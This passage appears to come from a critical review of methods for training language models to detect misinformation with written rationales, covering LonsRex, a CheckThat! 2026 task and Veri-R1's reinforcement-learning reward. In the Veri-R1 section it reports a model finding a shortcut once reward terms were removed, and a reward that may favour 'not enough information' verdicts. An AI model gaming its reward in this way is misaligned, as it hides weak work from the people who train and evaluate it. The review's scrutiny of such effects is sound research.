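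The gpt-oss-120b rationales may have made such poor training data because most of them reached "fake" verdicts. Wang and colleagues blame the rationales' excessive steps, which may also have contributed. But a student trained mostly on one verdict would tend to repeat it, and the Qwen3-4B student trained on this set scored only 57% on PolitiFact++, where two thirds of the items are real.

The LonsRex scores could shift the balance the other way, because they tend to penalise steps that confirm accurate details in a rationale for "fake" but not in one for "real". The selected set may therefore contain more rationales for "real" than the pool does, which would fit the drop in false alarms. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 200,000 rationales support each verdict, so a random sample with the same balance would make the fairest comparison.

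They also didn't test the self-attribution and mutual-attribution scores separately. This matters because both formulas, as printed, work against some of their stated aims. If the mutual-attribution score alone produced all of the improvement, for example, the leave-one-out scores for individual steps might be unnecessary.

### What do labels without rationales show?

Students trained on labels alone did badly. The Qwen3-4B student averaged 58.3%, less than a program that always answers "real", and got only 40% of PolitiFact++ right. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models need rationales to learn how claims relate to their labels.

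But the two kinds of student didn't learn from the same claims. The label-only students trained on all 316,000. The others trained only on claims where at least one generator agreed with the label, and each generator passed the filters on just 62–64% of the claims. Some failures were probably formatting errors, but the rate is still low for Qwen3-32B, which was right on about 82% of the test items with a plain prompt. Many training labels may be wrong, or may belong to short posts that nobody could judge without evidence. Filtering by verdict removes much of this noise, so a fair test would train the label-only students on the same claims as in the LonsRex set.

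The labels may also be predictable from cues unrelated to whether a claim is true. Fine-tuning needs so much data that researchers have built large misinformation datasets automatically, and *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* examines the biases in one of them. If a dataset labels everything from a news agency as real and everything from a list of dubious websites as fake, a student model can learn the sources' writing styles instead of checking facts. A rationale can even make this shortcut seem legitimate, with a step such as "the tone is consistent with professional reporting".

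Using recent test items, as Wang and colleagues did for MultiDis and EUDisinfo, prevents a student from recognising the exact claims but not from using this shortcut, because a news agency's style in 2024 is much like its style in 2018. Their duplicate check would also miss an article that appears twice with different openings.

The label-only students' poor results are some evidence that style alone is not enough to do well on the test sets, though noisy labels or the training method may have held these students back. They may also have learned cues that worked in the training data but failed elsewhere. Researchers could test this by removing outlet names, rewriting all the articles in one style, or leaving whole source datasets out of training.

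High scores against labels can hide such problems. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) covers 36 datasets of claims and nine of longer passages. It finds that accuracy and F1 are no longer enough to evaluate leading generative models, and that relying on them could lead to invalid conclusions.

### Did the rationales improve?

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B rate the finished rationales from 1 to 5 for misleadingness (lower is better), informativeness and readability. On GossipCop++, LonsRex-4B scored 2.13, 3.69 and 4.21, while Qwen3-32B scored 2.30, 3.67 and 4.05.

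The judge also wrote part of the pool the student learned from, so it may have preferred a familiar style. Because the misleadingness rating depends on agreement with the correct label, a more accurate model gets a better rating almost automatically. The biggest gap is that the table includes no student trained on unselected rationales, so even if the ratings are fair, it can't show whether the step scores improved the rationales.

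Verdict accuracy is a poor measure of whether the reasoning is valid. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) had Llama-2 7B generate solutions to yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The model got 59% of the answers right, but GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those correct solutions. Llama-2 is old and small, so the share should be higher for the Qwen3 generators. But a model can guess between "real" and "fake" as easily as between yes and no.

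They also trained models to rank solutions, using solutions with correct answers as the good examples. As they replaced these with solutions whose reasoning GPT-4 had also judged valid, the ranking models chose valid reasoning more often, but the accuracy of their chosen answers stayed about the same. So better training rationales can improve a model's judgement of reasoning without raising its accuracy. Accuracy could also rise without better rationales, so LonsRex's accuracy gain does not show that its rationales improved.

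To avoid relying on GPT-4, Kawabata and Sugawara had Llama-2 compare pairs of correct-answer solutions in a knockout tournament and used the winners for training. On the yes-or-no questions, the ranking model trained this way picked the one valid solution out of five in 39.0% of cases, compared with 30.1% after ordinary training and 20% by chance. The tournament also tended to favour longer rationales, so this method needs a length control too.

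### Ranking rationales by their verdicts

The 2026 edition of CheckThat!, an annual competition in automated fact-checking, included a task on choosing among rationales for claims about numbers and dates (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). For each claim in the training data, GPT-4o mini wrote 20 rationales based on retrieved evidence. Competitors had to rank them and derive a verdict from the best ones.

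The organisers count a rationale as relevant if it leads to the correct verdict, even though they wanted to assess the quality of the reasoning as well as the verdict. A version of the tower rationale with 1887 instead of 1889 would count as fully relevant. A system that guessed the right verdict could also rank the rationales perfectly by putting every one with that verdict first, without reading any of them.

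Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to predict whether a rationale's verdict matched the correct label. They describe its input as the claim and the rationale's verdict, so the model may not have seen the reasoning or the evidence. They compared it with a simpler model that used word frequencies and matching numbers from the claim, evidence and rationale. On English claims, the average F1 over the three verdicts (true, false and conflicting) was 59.0 with the fine-tuned model and 58.8 with the simpler one.

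The ranking results are also weak. *Recall@5* is the share of a claim's relevant rationales that a system places in the top five. Ranking 20 rationales at random would give an expected recall of 25% for any claim with at least one relevant rationale. The two systems scored 24.8% and 22.2%. They may have done better than chance, because claims with no relevant rationale could have lowered their scores, but we can't tell from these scores. Arabic results were higher, at 33.4% for a model trained specifically on Arabic text.

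Sinha and Shrestha also tried splitting each claim into at most two parts, and F1 fell from 59.0 to 55.8. They suggest that splitting adds noise. One likely source is that each part kept the whole claim's label during training. Splitting the tower claim this way, for example, would label "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as false.

### Rewarding evidence as well as the verdict

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, used reinforcement learning instead of choosing finished rationales. Their model searches a collection of documents up to three times, reasons about the results, then gives a verdict and lists its evidence. Wang and colleagues had avoided reinforcement learning because a reward based on two labels carries so little information. Veri-R1 adds information by comparing the model's evidence $E$ with the evidence $G$ that annotators marked:

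$$R = 2c\,w + \frac{|E \cap G|}{|E \cup G|} + f.$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is 1 for correct formatting. The *validity weight* $w$ is 1 if the model finds all the marked evidence, 0.5 if it finds more than half, and 0 if it finds half or less. When the correct verdict is "not enough information", $w$ is always 1.

The weight is meant to stop a model from getting credit for checking one part of a claim and guessing the rest. This suits "supported", which requires every part to be true, better than "refuted". Suppose the annotators marked two passages for the tower claim, one for its date and one for its place:

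| Verdict | Evidence listed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted (correct) | Both passages | 4 |
| Refuted (correct) | Date only | 1.5 |
| Supported (wrong) | Both passages | 2 |

The date alone refutes the claim, yet a model that lists both passages and gives the wrong verdict scores higher than one that cites only the date and gives the right verdict. This doesn't happen if annotators mark only the passages needed to refute the claim.

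Both parts of the reward helped the model find evidence. Without the evidence term, Qwen2.5-3B's evidence score improved for about 40 training steps and then declined. Without the validity weight, the share of its responses that included all the marked evidence fell sharply after 60 steps. He et al. concluded that the model had found a shortcut. These tests measure either evidence alone or verdicts and evidence together, so they don't show whether the extra rewards made the verdicts themselves more accurate.

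The trained model improved on all five test sets, gaining an average of 9.4 points in verdict accuracy. A model trained with the same reward, but on evidence supplied in advance, gained 5.1 points, so practice at searching probably helped as well. On FEVER, the share of responses with the right verdict and exactly the right evidence rose from 5% to 46% for supported claims and from 2% to 47% for refuted ones.

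On scientific claims, more than half of the improvement on this combined measure came from "not enough information" claims, for which the test doesn't require the model to find all the evidence. The reward may encourage that verdict. A model that can't find the evidence gets no verdict reward for "supported" or "refuted", even if it guesses correctly, but can still earn the full 2 points for "not enough information".

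He and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on reasoning written by GPT-4o, which is closer to LonsRex's approach. The model's verdict accuracy fell on three of the five test sets, stayed the same on one and rose by about a point on the fifth. A Llama model of similar size gained between 0.1 and 3 points.
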